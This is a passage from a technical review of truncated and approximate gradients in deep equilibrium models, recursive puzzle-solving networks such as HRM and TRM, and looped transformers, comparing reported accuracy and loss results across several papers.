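Pretraining reduced the phantom gradient's lead over the solver-based gradient from 1.78 points to 0.17. Pretraining can't explain the whole difference, because the phantom gradient without pretraining still beat the solver-based gradient with it by 1.1 points. The one-step gradient is a cruder approximation and gave no gain, so accuracy did not simply rise with the size of the gradient error. Nguyen and Mauch report one result per setting, with no measure of spread, which makes the smaller differences hard to interpret.

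Numerical stability could also contribute. As a approaches 1, the exact multiplier 1/(1 − a) grows without limit, reaching 100 at a = 0.99. With five damped terms and λ = 0.5, the multiplier is at most 2.5 for any a between 0 and 1. This limit works rather like gradient clipping, which made a large difference in Geiping and colleagues' full-batch training, and it would help optimisation.

Geng and colleagues also noticed that backpropagating through a few real steps kept the Jacobian's spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue, close to 1 for the damped layer. When they evaluated the series directly at the equilibrium, the spectral radius sometimes surged and the gradients exploded. They call this stabilising effect of the real steps implicit regularisation of the Jacobian. It was evidently too weak on Wikitext-103, where the phantom gradient matched the solver-based one only in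 the models with an explicit penalty.

All of these comparisons have a weak baseline, because the solver-based gradient is itself approximate. In *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models*, McCallum, Arora and Foster (2025) designed an iteration that can be run backwards to reconstruct every step and calculate the exact gradient of the finite computation. Perplexity on Wikitext-103 fell from 24.0 to 23.2, and CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 93.8% to 94.4%. They suspect that the exact gradient is largely responsible, but they also changed the solver and, for images, the architecture, so the comparison does not isolate the gradient's effect. The phantom gradient's 95.0% on CIFAR-10 is still higher, though it came from a different architecture.

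### Two terms fail where one and three succeed

An extra term of the series does not always improve training. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026) show this with a simple model in *Gradient descent dynamics for deep equilibrium models*. The model is y = θ₁x + θ₂y, so its equilibrium is y = θ₁x/(1 − θ₂). With m terms, the gradient is 1 − θ₂^m times the exact one, as in the scalar case above.

Suppose the target is y = x, and training starts at θ₁ = √8 and θ₂ = 0. With very small steps, training keeps θ₁² + (1 − θ₂)² constant, in this case at 9. The only solution it can reach is θ₁ = 2.12 and θ₂ = −1.12, and on the way there θ₂ must pass −1. At that point the factors are:

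| Terms | Factor at θ₂ = −1 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 − (−1) = 2 | Learns the target |
| Two | 1 − (−1)² = 0 | Stops at y = 1.12x |
| Three | 1 − (−1)³ = 2 | Learns the target |
| Two, damped with λ = 0.5 | 1 − 0² = 1 | Learns the target |

The two-term update shrinks to zero as θ₂ approaches −1, although the exact gradient there is not zero. This is an optimisation failure, because the model never fits its target. The example is somewhat artificial, because the solution has θ₂ below −1, where applying the layer repeatedly would not converge. Dandapanthula and Ramdas assume a solver that finds the equilibrium anyway. They prove that any fixed number of terms works for a single nonlinear unit that starts close enough to its target.

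They also trained a small image model on CIFAR-10 once with each method. Test accuracy was 81.6% with one term, 83.0% with two, 60.0% with three and 85.3% with a five-step phantom gradient. They did not train one with the exact gradient. With three terms, the solver finished far from an equilibrium, which may account for much of the poor result. In single updates from accurately solved equilibria, three terms gave a less accurate gradient than two but reduced the loss by 17% to 25% more, so a gradient's accuracy does not reliably predict how much one step will reduce the loss.

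### A puzzle solver that needed a longer gradient

The one-step gradient did much more harm in small networks that solve puzzles by repeatedly revising an answer. In 2025, Wang and colleagues introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters and learns from about 1,000 examples. Each pass alternates between two small networks, calling them six times, and backpropagates through only the last two calls. Training allows up to 16 passes per puzzle, with a separate loss for each, and no gradient flows from one pass to the next.

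The justification for using only two calls was that the state should have reached an equilibrium by then. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) points out in *Less is More: Recursive Reasoning with Tiny Networks* that HRM makes only four calls before assuming equilibrium. The state was still changing noticeably even in a longer run that HRM's developers had published as evidence.

Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), released in October 2025, uses a single two-layer network. One recursion updates a reasoning state six times and then the answer once. Each pass has three recursions, and training backpropagates through all seven calls of the last one. On Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard Sudokus, these were the shares of test puzzles solved:

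| Model | Calls per pass | Calls with gradient | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 6 | 2 | 55.0% |
| TRM with one-step gradient | 21 | 2 | 56.5% |
| TRM with short recursions | 6 | 3 | 73.7% |
| TRM | 21 | 7 | 87.4% |

The test set had about 423,000 puzzles, so the choice of puzzles can't explain a 31-point difference. Truncation should have helped here if it were a useful regulariser, because there were only 1,000 distinct training puzzles and adding layers to TRM made it overfit. In the third row, six calls with a gradient through three of them scored higher than 21 calls with a gradient through two.

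TRM still computes no gradient through 14 of its 21 calls, so the experiment compares two truncated gradients of different lengths. Jolicoeur-Martineau also tried backpropagating through only the last four calls, but this did not improve generalisation. Iterating to a real equilibrium would have better justified the one-step gradient, but it made generalisation worse.

Later work shows that accuracy depends on more than the length of the gradient. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) retuned TRM and reached 88.3% at the best point in training, but accuracy fell to 77.3% by the end. Their own model keeps a running average of its state, with different parts averaging over different lengths of time. It also makes 21 calls and differentiates seven, yet it ended at 91.2%. Without the averaging, it fitted 99.3% of its training puzzles but solved only 55.0% of the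 test puzzles. So a model with a longer gradient can still overfit and score as badly as HRM. The TRM comparison reports only test accuracy, so it is unclear whether the one-step gradient made the network overfit or kept it from learning.

### How much of the recursion to differentiate

The best number of rounds to backpropagate through seems to depend on how far information has to travel. In *Tiny Recursive Message Passing*, Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) trained networks in which each Sudoku cell exchanges messages with related cells. Accuracy more than doubled when they raised the number of rounds that carried a gradient from 12 to 24 and kept the total number of rounds the same. Truncation did more harm in a design where messages between cells pass through an intermediate node and so need two rounds instead of one. Mazes, where information has to cross a much larger grid,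 needed gradients through the most rounds.

Backpropagating through more steps does not always help, though. In *Diffusion as a Training Curriculum for Timestep-Free Iterative Reasoning*, Drozdova, Sirbu and colleagues (2026) got better results on Sudoku-Extreme by backpropagating through a few steps than through one or 16. They attribute the decline at 16 to vanishing gradients. *Learned Relay Representations for Forward-Thinking Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) reports the same accuracy on these puzzles for two, three and four steps, but less reliable training at the longer lengths. In both papers, longer gradients made optimisation harder, and neither paper gives evidence that truncation reduced overfitting.

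*How Much Gradient Does Truncated Backprop Lose in Looped Transformers?* (Merin, 2026) compares the dropped part of the gradient with the whole in looped language models, which run their text through the same block of layers several times. In Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, keeping only the last of 32 loops lost 90% of the gradient, and keeping the last eight still lost 36%. In most of the models, the loss shrank roughly geometrically with each loop kept, as in the scalar case, where keeping k terms loses a share a^k. The exception was Ouro, where the signal grew as it travelled back, and keeping two of four loops lost 81%.

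Dropping most of the gradient can do little damage. When Merin fine-tuned a Parcae model with a gradient through only one of its 32 loops, truncation initially dropped about 80% of the gradient, but the language-modelling loss ended only about 0.04 higher than with the full gradient. By comparison, training the loop at all lowered the loss by 0.18. The share of the gradient that truncation dropped also fell during fine-tuning in three of four models. These were short runs on models that had already learned to use their loops, so truncation may do more harm when training starts from scratch.

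Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Truncate or Not?*, studied training from scratch in nearly 600 runs, with models of 58 million to 919 million parameters. They fitted a formula for how much larger the looped block would have to be, without looping, to give the same loss. With T loops, of which the last B carry a gradient, its effective size is multiplied by

exp[1.11 × (1 − T^(−0.24) B^(−1.02))]

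For four loops, this gives 2.50 with a full gradient, 2.05 with a gradient through two loops and 1.36 with a gradient through one. Truncation therefore always makes the result worse for a given model and amount of text.

Truncating gradients can still help if the number of loops is fixed in advance, because the computation saved can go into a larger model or more training text. But if developers can choose the number of loops, they get better results by using fewer and backpropagating through all of them. Backpropagating through a loop takes about twice as much computation as running it forwards, so four loops with a gradient through one take the same computation as two loops with gradients through both (4 + 2 = 2 + 4). However, the effective size is 1.36 times the original with four loops and 1.91 times with two. In Xiong and colleagues' runs with equal computation, full gradients through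 fewer loops consistently gave lower loss on held-out text.
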